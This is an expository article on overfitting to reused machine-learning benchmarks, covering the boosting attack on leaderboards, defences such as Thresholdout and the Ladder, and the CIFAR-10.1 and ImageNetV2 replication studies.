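# Fresh test sets as evidence on overfitting to reused benchmarks

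## Reused test sets and how a fresh one checks them

A machine learning benchmark is a shared task with a fixed set of examples on which researchers score competing models. In ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark, the model assigns each photograph one of 1,000 categories, and its score is the share of photographs it labels correctly. Benchmarks let research groups compare their work, and the field measures much of its progress by them. The same test examples stay in use for years. By 2019, researchers had published hundreds of results on one ImageNet test set of 50,000 images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

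A rising score on a heavily reused test set has two possible explanations. The models may have become better at recognizing images in general, or years of trial and error may have selected models that happen to suit the 50,000 test images. One way to find out is to collect new images by the original procedure and score the existing models on them. The result can be hard to interpret, because a score can also fall on new data for reasons unrelated to reuse.

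### Training, validation and test data

A program trains a model by adjusting the numbers inside it until its answers on the training examples are mostly right. High accuracy on those examples proves little, since the model may have memorized them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorizes the answers to past papers, scores 100% if the old questions come up again, and may freeze if they don't. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets about 90% on old and new questions alike, so it takes new questions to tell the two apart.

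So researchers hold data back, a step that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. They usually hold back two portions. During development, they use the validation set to choose the design, the training length and the hyperparameters (settings that a person fixes before training starts), and they expect to consult it repeatedly. The test set, or holdout, is for the final score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe a textbook workflow in which researchers use the test set only once, but note that actual practice differs greatly from this.

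ImageNet's creators released a validation set of 50,000 images, but most later papers both developed and scored their models on it. Because the field ranks published models by those scores, the set also serves as a test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet.

### What a test score estimates

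Researchers care about population accuracy, the accuracy a model would have on unlimited fresh data from the same source. Nobody can observe it, any more than one can observe the average height of a country's people without measuring everybody. A test set gives an estimate in the way a random sample of people does. Suppose the test examples are a random draw from the source, and the researchers settled on the model without looking at them. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin, which comes up "correct" with a probability *p* equal to the population accuracy. The test score is the average over *n* tosses. It is right on average, and its typical error (one standard deviation) is

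$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The typical error is largest at *p* = 0.5, so with 2,500 examples it is at most one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it takes about 10,000 examples, the size of many popular test sets, for a 95% chance that measured accuracy is within one point of population accuracy. A guarantee that doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation takes about 15,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the test set's size, so halving it takes four times the data. A model with a population accuracy of 90% has a typical error of 0.3 points on 10,000 examples, which is small, though thousands of papers a year emphasize gains of a point or less.

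The whole calculation rests on the model having no connection with the test examples. That holds for the first model anyone scores.

### How later models come to depend on the test set

Suppose two ways of preparing the training images each give a population accuracy of 90%, but by luck the first scores 90.3% and the second 89.8% on a set of 10,000 test images. The researcher keeps the first and publishes it. Another group tries ten variations of the published recipe and keeps the one with the top score, whose lead is also partly luck. The recipe now contains several choices that were kept because they suited these 10,000 images, so the final model's score probably overstates its population accuracy, even though nobody trained on the test images.

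Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, argues that the assumption behind the classic method fails as soon as a team changes its model in response to an earlier holdout score, because the model then depends on the holdout data. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe a closed feedback loop between the model builder and the test set, in which the *k*-th model in a sequence can incorporate at least *k* − 1 bits of information (yes-or-no answers) about how the earlier models did. The loop also runs through the published literature, because researchers take ideas from earlier papers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that those papers presumably report only the best of the many models scored on the test set.

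When many models are scored on one test set, the best one tends to look better than it is, even if no score influences the design of later models. If each score has a 5% chance of being off by more than a point, the chance that at least one of 20 independent scores is off by that much is 64%. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), this is little cause for concern if the test set has at least ten thousand examples and the experimenter designs all the models before scoring any. If the experimenter instead sees the first *i* − 1 scores before designing model *i*, the possible error in the worst case grows far faster with the number of models.

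Scores on a reused test set can overstate accuracy because people chose models using earlier scores on the same test set. This is called adaptive overfitting. The adaptivity gap measures it as a model's score on the reused test set minus its population accuracy.

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. This can easily happen when a language model trains on web pages that include a benchmark's questions and answers. Adaptive overfitting is a separate problem that arises when developers make choices based on test scores. Keeping the test examples secret prevents contamination but not adaptive overfitting, since developers still see the scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) states that the dependence on feedback persists even when the test set is hidden and no test examples appear in training.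 Contamination can also occur without adaptive overfitting, for example in a test set on which nobody has yet published a score.

A change in the data source can lower a model's score without any overfitting to the test set. Cell phones in photographs from the late 2000s look different from those in photographs taken a decade later. A model that learned from the older pictures may well do worse on the newer ones, even if its builders never looked at a test score.

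### Splitting the drop into three parts

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that, before statisticians devised ways to protect a holdout during reuse, the only known safe approach was to collect a fresh one each time an analysis depended on earlier validation results. Few groups can afford that, so a single audit after years of use is more realistic. Ideally, a benchmark's creators would have split a larger collection at random at the start and kept one half hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for ImageNet or for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, so they built replicates, new test sets that follow the original collection procedure as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they used the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, kept to images from a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same labeling instructions.

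Call the old test set *S* and its source *D*, the new test set *S′* and its source *D′*, and write *A* for one model's accuracy on each. Recht and colleagues state their decomposition in error rates. In accuracies it reads

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

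The equation is true by arithmetic, since the two population accuracies in the middle cancel. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's population accuracy on the old source and on the new one.

Suppose a model scores 90.0% on the old test set and 84.1% on the replicate, a drop of 5.9 points. Here are two invented histories that would both produce those scores:

| | History A | History B |
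|---|---|---|
| Score on the old test set | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Population accuracy, old source | 89.2 | 85.3 |
| Population accuracy, new source | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Score on the new test set | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Adaptivity gap | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Distribution gap | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Sampling error | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In history A, reuse barely inflated the old score, and the new images are harder. In history B, reuse caused most of the drop. A researcher sees only the two scores, which are the same in both histories, and so can't tell from this one model which history is true.

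The new test set played no role in building the model, so the ordinary formula for sampling error applies again. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 new images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most two. Sampling error in the new set therefore cannot account for most of a 5.9-point drop.

The first part includes more than its name suggests. It includes sampling error in the model's score on the old test set, which would be there without any reuse. It also includes contamination, because a model that trained on test items will score above its population accuracy. Separating contamination from adaptive overfitting takes evidence that the equation doesn't provide, such as a search of the training data.

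### Models of different ages

Recht and colleagues learned more by scoring many models from about a decade of research. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If reuse inflates scores, it should inflate theirs the most, and some of their apparent gains should disappear on new data. The next table also uses invented numbers, with a distribution gap of six points for every model and no sampling error.

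| Model | Old test set | New test set, no adaptive overfitting | New test set, growing adaptive overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Middle | 86 | 80 | 78 |
| Late | 92 | 86 | 79 |

If each generation of models gains six points on the old test set and there is no adaptive overfitting, the new test set shows the same gains. If successive generations instead have adaptivity gaps of zero, two and seven points, the gains on the new set shrink to four points and then one. These diminishing returns are the sign of adaptive overfitting. On a plot of new scores against old ones, they produce a curve that flattens toward the top, while a constant drop gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet showed any flattening. Gains on the old sets came with larger gains on the new ones, slightly larger for one benchmark and clearly larger for the other.

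Such a result rules out the most damaging pattern, in which reported progress is mostly an artifact of reuse. But Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might inflate every model's score by roughly the same amount. If each of the three models above had an adaptivity gap of two points, the gains on the new set would match those on the old, and the two points would be mistaken for part of the distribution gap. The researchers think detecting this would require new test data that truly come from the original source.

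If accuracy is two points lower on fresh data for every model, the benchmark still identifies the best model, but its accuracy figures are two points too high. Choosing a model by its benchmark rank becomes a problem when the model that ranks first on the reused test set doesn't rank first on fresh data. When two models are close, though, a change of order is weak evidence of overfitting, since sampling error alone can swap them.

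The test also assumes that the distribution gap does not shrink as models improve, but it may, because better models may lose less accuracy on harder images. If the three models had distribution gaps of six, four and one points, adding their adaptivity gaps of zero, two and five would make every model drop by exactly six points. Such exact cancellation would be a coincidence on one benchmark and even less likely on several, so partial cancellation is more plausible.

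### Kinds of study

Researchers have studied overfitting to reused test sets in several ways, which differ in how well they isolate the adaptivity gap. Rebuilt test sets include CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the replicates by Recht and colleagues, and GSM1k, a new set of grade-school mathematics problems for language models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that Yadav and Bottou observed no overfitting on a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Any rebuilt set risks a distribution gap.

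Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. Teams submit models repeatedly and see their scores on one holdout set, while a separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the rankings on the two sets in over one hundred competitions. Where the organizers drew both sets at random from one pool, there is no distribution gap between them.

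Other researchers deliberately create the adaptivity they study. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) tunes on the test set, which textbooks forbid, and examines whether benchmark rankings stay valid afterwards. Bertran and colleagues use AI research agents that propose, run and select machine-learning experiments on their own. The agents get feedback from a validation set. The researchers have a record of the search and score the results afterwards on a fresh sample held out from the same data.

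Agents of this kind can also work on an alignment metric, which is a score meant to show whether an AI system behaves as intended, such as its rate of deceptive or harmful answers. Fresh examples can show whether the score holds up on new cases, but not whether it measures the intended behavior.

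## How badly reuse could mislead in the worst case

If researchers design all their models before they see any score, one test set can serve a great many of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this case. Take one model and *n* test examples that played no part in its design. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the model's score misses its population accuracy by more than *ε* to at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With *k* such models, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most *k* times as large:

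$$\Pr[\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for *ε* gives a margin that covers all *k* scores at once with 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

On 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows this slowly because the error for $k$ models and $n$ examples is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

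### The boosting attack

The margin no longer holds once a model can depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with what they call the boosting attack. Suppose a competition asks for yes-or-no labels on 10,000 test examples, and the organizers keep the true labels secret. Participants submit a list of 10,000 answers and see what share is right. The attacker has no model and never looks at the examples. The attack has four steps:

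1. Write 1,000 lists of 10,000 answers, tossing a coin for each answer.
2. Submit every list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that score at least 50% and throw the others away.
4. For each test example, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the resulting list.

A random list scores close to 50%, with a typical error of half a percentage point. The kept lists are the half that scored higher by chance, and they average about 50.4%. On any one test example, about 500 lists vote, and on average 252 of them are right. The number of right votes varies by about 11 from one example to the next, so two extra right votes change the outcome on only a minority of examples, but that is enough to make the majority right on about 57% of all examples.

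Discarding the low-scoring lists wastes information, because reversing every answer in a list that is right on 49.6% of the examples makes it right on 50.4%. If the attacker reverses these lists and takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the majority is right on about 60% of the test examples. The same method does no better than chance on fresh examples, so its population accuracy is 50% and its adaptivity gap is about ten points.

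None of the first 1,000 scores was misleading, since even the highest, about 51.6%, was well within the 2.3-point margin. The large error came from the last list, which the attacker built from the other scores. If the attacker had written that list before seeing any scores, the chance of a ten-point error would have been less than one in 10⁸⁰.

The next table compares the margin for lists written in advance with the gain from flipping and voting, both in percentage points on 10,000 examples.

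| Random lists submitted | 95% margin if all lists are written in advance | Gain from flipping and voting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 28.8 |

As long as the gain is small, it is roughly $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$. Blum and Hardt prove that their version, without flipping, also gains on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Their proof allows each reported score to be off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point here, so rounding scores to the nearest whole percent doesn't stop the attack. With more than two classes the attacker gains less, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* explains.

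An analyst can also overfit a holdout set without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no model can beat 50% accuracy on fresh data. Following a common procedure, the simulated analyst finds attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and keeps those whose correlation in the holdout has the same sign and is reasonably strong. She then builds a classifier that takes a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scores over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data, because she used the same holdout to select the attributes and to score the classifier.

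### How large a test set adaptive use can require

The two columns of the table imply very different test-set sizes. For 1,000 models designed in advance, about 53,000 examples are enough to keep every score within one point of the model's true accuracy with 95% confidence. Limiting the flip-and-vote attacker to a one-point gain takes about a million examples.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rates at which the number of examples must grow to answer all of an analyst's *k* questions to within *α* of the truth. Each question is about the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy, where each prediction counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the analyst chooses all the questions in advance, the number of examples has to grow like $\log(k)/\alpha^2$. If she can choose each question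 after seeing the earlier replies, and the replies are plain test-set averages, it has to grow like $k/\alpha^2$.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) proved in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that adding independent random noise to each reply reduces how fast the required test set size grows with the number of questions, from *k* to about $\sqrt{k}$. Bassily and colleagues sharpened the required size to $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error, leaving out logarithmic factors.

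The boosting attack gives a feel for where the square root comes from. The attacker needs to know which side of 50% each list falls on, and the typical distance from 50% is only half a point. If the organizers add noise with a typical size of two points to every score, many decisions to keep or flip a list go wrong, and the final gain drops from ten points to about 2.4. An honest participant whose model is ten points ahead can still see the lead. When the noise has typical size *s*, well above the sampling error of a single score, the gain is about

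$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2\pi n s}.$$

More noise reduces the attacker's gain but makes every score less accurate. A sensible compromise is to set both the noise and the gain to *α*, which requires about $\sqrt{k}/(2\pi\alpha^2)$ examples. This calculation covers only one attack, but Bassily and colleagues prove that the same kind of rate suffices against any analyst.

### Why no practical method does much better

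*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no other way of answering that runs in a reasonable time can bring the requirement back down to $\log k$. In the proof, the analyst knows the full population and tries to find out which *n* examples the test set contains.

The analyst does this with a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing pirated films and software. A seller hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that a copy blended from several of these still identifies at least one of the customers involved. In the proof, test examples correspond to customers and the replies to the blended copy. About *n*² well-chosen questions expose one test example. The analyst excludes it from later questions and repeats the process until she has identified nearly all the examples, after about *n*³ questions in total. By then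 the replies depend on only the few examples she has not identified, and she can easily find a question that gets a badly wrong reply.

*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) gives a more efficient code that exposes a whole test set of *n* examples with about *n*² questions. Answering *k* questions accurately therefore takes at least about $\sqrt{k}$ examples. Adding noise to the answers achieves this at a fixed accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, so at that accuracy the two results nearly determine how many examples are needed.

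The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The data also need enough attributes. With *d* yes-or-no attributes there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible examples, and a test set much larger than that would represent the whole population faithfully whatever the analyst asked. With unlimited computing time, a method by Dwork and colleagues can answer a number of adaptive questions that grows almost exponentially with *n*, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible examples. Steinke and Ullman show that even unlimited computing time is not enough when the number of attributes reaches the order of *n*². Hardt and Ullman cite genetic studies of rare diseases, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome, as a real case of many attributes and few examples.

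### The reusable holdout

An analyst usually has training data as well, and this makes a more economical protection possible. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* presents an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. When she proposes a model, Thresholdout computes its accuracy on both sets and compares them:

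- If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst could have computed that figure herself, so she learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Most replies reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with its size, *n*, as long as the analyst overfits to the training data fewer than roughly *n*² times.

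The noise works because it makes the algorithm satisfy differential privacy, a condition from research on protecting personal data. Under this condition, replacing any single example barely changes the probability of any reply. The analyst can then learn general facts about the data but very little about the quirks of particular examples, and overfitting depends on those quirks. The protection also covers anything she computes from the replies, however she chooses her next question.

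In the simulation with random attributes, Thresholdout removed the false 63% accuracy. The accuracy it reported was off by up to four points, the size of the threshold. In a second run, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a weak real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both runs used far less noise than the proof requires. Taken literally, the theorem's constants require more than ten million holdout examples to answer 1,000 questions to within four points, even with a budget of one overfitted model. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the required holdout size grows.

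### The Ladder

The leaderboard of a competition has an easier job than answering every question accurately, since it only has to display the best score so far. Blum and Hardt built the Ladder around this smaller demand. The organizers choose a step size *η*, and the algorithm handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's accuracy on the test set.
2. If it beats the displayed best score by more than *η*, display the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
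3. Otherwise leave the display as it was. The participant sees the old number again and learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

The proof that this works counts how much a participant can learn. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and each update raises the display by about *η* or more, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ updates. With a five-point step that is about 20, however many models a participant submits. A complete record of the feedback needs only the time and value of each update, which takes about

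$$B = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

bits. Each possible record leads a given participant to one particular next model, so the models they could ever submit number at most $2^B$. Nobody needs the test set to write down that list of possible models, which means the bound for models designed in advance applies to the whole list. The resulting error is about $\eta + \sqrt{B/n}$. A larger step shortens the list but makes the display coarser, and the best compromise gives an error of order

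$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples. Even with the best step size, the proven bound on its error is about 16 points, more than the boosting attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee is more useful with a million submissions. The bound is then about 19 points, while on an ordinary leaderboard an attacker could recover practically every label by submitting a million random lists. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even when participants write all their submissions in advance. This limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better guarantee may be possible.

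The Ladder does much better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels on a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size from the data. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by letting only the lists that raised the displayed score vote. An ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inaccurate, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as what the best random list would gain by luck. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so among 1,000 random lists only about seven would set a new record even if the smallest improvement counted, and a vote among seven lists gains little.

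The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a required test-set size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The guarantee also assumes a single ranking, and Allouah and Duchi prove that the protection can weaken when a leaderboard ranks models on several criteria.

### Hostile analysts and ordinary researchers

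The proofs and attacks assume an analyst who is trying to mislead. Ordinary researchers submit trained models rather than random guesses, and they seldom try to extract the test labels from the scores. The analyst in the proofs of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman also knows the population from the start, and a researcher who knew that much would not need a test set. Blum and Hardt examined a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 scored submissions and 3,600 leaderboard examples, and found that the public scores were mostly within ordinary sampling error of the final ones. In a yes-or-no contest of that size, an attacker could have gained about 21 points by submitting the same number of random lists of labels.

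Reuse can still mislead well-intentioned analysts, though. The analyst who reached a false 63% was following a common recipe, although overfitting was unusually easy because her data had no signal and as many attributes as training examples. For 1,000 models and 10,000 yes-or-no examples, the theory allows an adaptivity gap anywhere from almost zero to ten points. Where real research falls in that range depends on how researchers use the scores, and finding out requires fresh data.

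## Rebuilt test sets for image classification

Recht and colleagues gathered fresh data for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 is small and takes little compute to experiment on, so researchers have probably tuned more models on it. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images, each with roughly 100 times as many pixels, and for years many research groups could not afford to develop models on it. One might therefore expect more adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10.

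### Building CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its creators took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that other researchers had gathered by entering some 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out the pictures that showed the right kind of object, and the creators checked the students' choices.

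Recht and colleagues could draw new images from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, because it still held many unused pictures. They traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its search keyword, because the mix of keywords affects what a class looks like. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. For each class they took the 25 most common keywords, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and copied their proportions.

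One of the researchers then took the role of the students. Following the original instruction sheet, the researcher looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and chose about 9,000 suitable new ones in all. A colleague took the role of CIFAR-10's creators and removed unclear images. The team also removed close copies of images already in CIFAR-10 and kept 2,000 images, which make up CIFAR-10.1. With 2,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a model with 90% accuracy is about one percentage point either way. A larger set might have used up the good images for rare keywords and left only odd ones. This nearly happened with "alley cat", for which the researcher had to look at every remaining image. Nobody ran a model on the new images until the set was finished, so model predictions could not influence the selection.

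### Building ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's validation set, almost all of which came from Flickr. They searched Flickr for photographs from the year after ImageNet's final public release in July 2012, and extended the search to two years for classes with too few pictures. Searching the original dates would have kept the period identical, but ImageNet's creators might already have taken most of the good pictures from those years. The researchers sorted the results by upload date because Flickr may rank relevance using models trained on ImageNet, which would have favored pictures that such models already recognize. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

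The researchers next checked which candidates showed the right object. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Every grid included at least six original validation images, so the same workers rated old and new images together. Pictures of African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Pictures of nails (the fasteners) scored much lower because many workers took "nail" to mean a fingernail.

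ImageNet's creators kept an image if enough workers agreed on it, but they did not publish the threshold for each class, so Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency. For each class, they sorted the old images into five bands, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old images.

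Finally, the researchers reviewed every image by hand and replaced wrong or near-duplicate ones over 33 rounds. In one round they noticed that about half the pictures of great white sharks showed museum models or statues, far more than in the original set, and they replaced some with pictures of live sharks. Some of these choices were subjective and may have changed the mix of images a little. The large drop in accuracy also appeared on the first version of the set, before this review.

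### Large drops, nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues scored 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and more than 60 on ImageNetV2, from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best models of 2018. Every model was less accurate on the new test set than on the original. The table gives some of the results in percent, with rank 1 as the best model.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
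|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, small version | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
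| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy, another common measure on ImageNet, counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the annual ImageNet contest had scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

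The order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the top four and bottom five kept their places, and no model moved more than four places. On ImageNet, PNASNet nominally fell from first on the old test set to third on the new one, but it scored 72.2% there, the same as first-place NASNet, and the sampling error is almost a full point.

The new scores also lie close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. With accuracies in percentage points, the fitted lines are

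$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad A_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,A_{\text{old}} - 72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet:}\quad A_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,A_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet set. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new one, and the model scored 67.0%.

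Both slopes are above 1, so neither benchmark shows the diminishing returns that growing adaptive overfitting would cause. The slope is higher on CIFAR-10, where overfitting had seemed more likely. The first version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), reported a slope of 1.62 from about 30 models. The later version added several models trained with AutoAugment, which automatically searches for useful ways to alter the training images, and the best of these had the smallest drop of any model.

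Even small improvements on the old test set often carried over to the new one. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, added 0.12 points to one network's score on the old CIFAR-10 test set and about 1.5 points on the new one. Hardt and Recht conclude that continuing to improve on the old test set seems to be the best strategy for doing well on the new one.

### Why the researchers blamed harder images

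The lines make it unlikely that overfitting is growing, but they don't explain why every model lost accuracy. Recht and colleagues tested several possible causes on CIFAR-10, where a typical VGG or ResNet model lost about eight percentage points.

| Possible cause | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The old test set contains close copies of training images, which models get right from memory | Searched for them and found about 800 among 10,000 test images | Explains at most one point of the drop |
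| Developers chose settings that suit the old images | Searched for the VGG settings that work best on the new images | Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.8% |
| Models had never trained on images like the new ones | Added half the new images to the training data and tested on the other half | Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials |
| The new set has too few ships | Built a version with equal numbers in each class | Weaker models gained about 0.3 points and the best model gained nothing |

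None of these comes near eight points. People did not find the new images harder either. Nine graduate students labeled the images that were hardest for the models in each set, about 5% of the total, without knowing which set an image came from. On average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. The experiment used only 115 new images, and the researchers call it preliminary.

The researchers trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, and the best network was right 53.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This is some evidence against a difference between the two sets of images, but with only 3,200 training images the network may have been too weak to detect a subtle one.

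The strongest evidence for harder images comes from ImageNet. Recht and colleagues drew three correctly labeled test sets from the same Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for choosing images. For ImageNetV2, they matched selection frequencies to those of the old set. For the second set, they took ten random images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For the third, they took the ten images per class that workers had selected most often.

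| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old set | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The models were the same in every row, so past reuse of the old test set cannot explain the differences between rows. Changing the rule alone moved average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and best convolutional networks published after AlexNet (leaving out a few small ones designed to match it). On the images that workers agreed about most, the models scored higher than they had on the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that small differences in how people choose and check images had probably caused the drop.

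This explanation left a puzzle, however, because workers had selected the ImageNetV2 images slightly more often than the old ones (0.73 against 0.71). If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, the new set should have been slightly easier.

### How harder images can produce a straight line

Recht and colleagues also proposed a simple model of how harder images could lower every classifier's score without changing the ranking. Each image has a difficulty *τ* and each classifier has a skill *s*. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A classifier whose skill equals an image's difficulty has a 50% chance of labeling it correctly, and one whose skill exceeds the difficulty by 1 has about an 84% chance.

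Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A classifier then answers correctly whenever *s* is larger than *τ* plus a random disturbance that follows the standard bell curve. The sum of the difficulty and the disturbance also follows a bell curve, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² + 1, so the classifier's accuracy is

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

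Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides turns accuracy into a number that rises in a straight line with skill. This is called the probit scale. Writing this equation for the old and the new test set and eliminating *s* gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}.$$

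A line on this scale fits all the ImageNet models, whose scores on the old set range from 21% to 83%. The ordinary line fits only the neural networks well. For a Fisher vector model, an older method that scored 35.1% on the old set, the ordinary line predicts 18.8% on the new set, but the model scored 24.1%.

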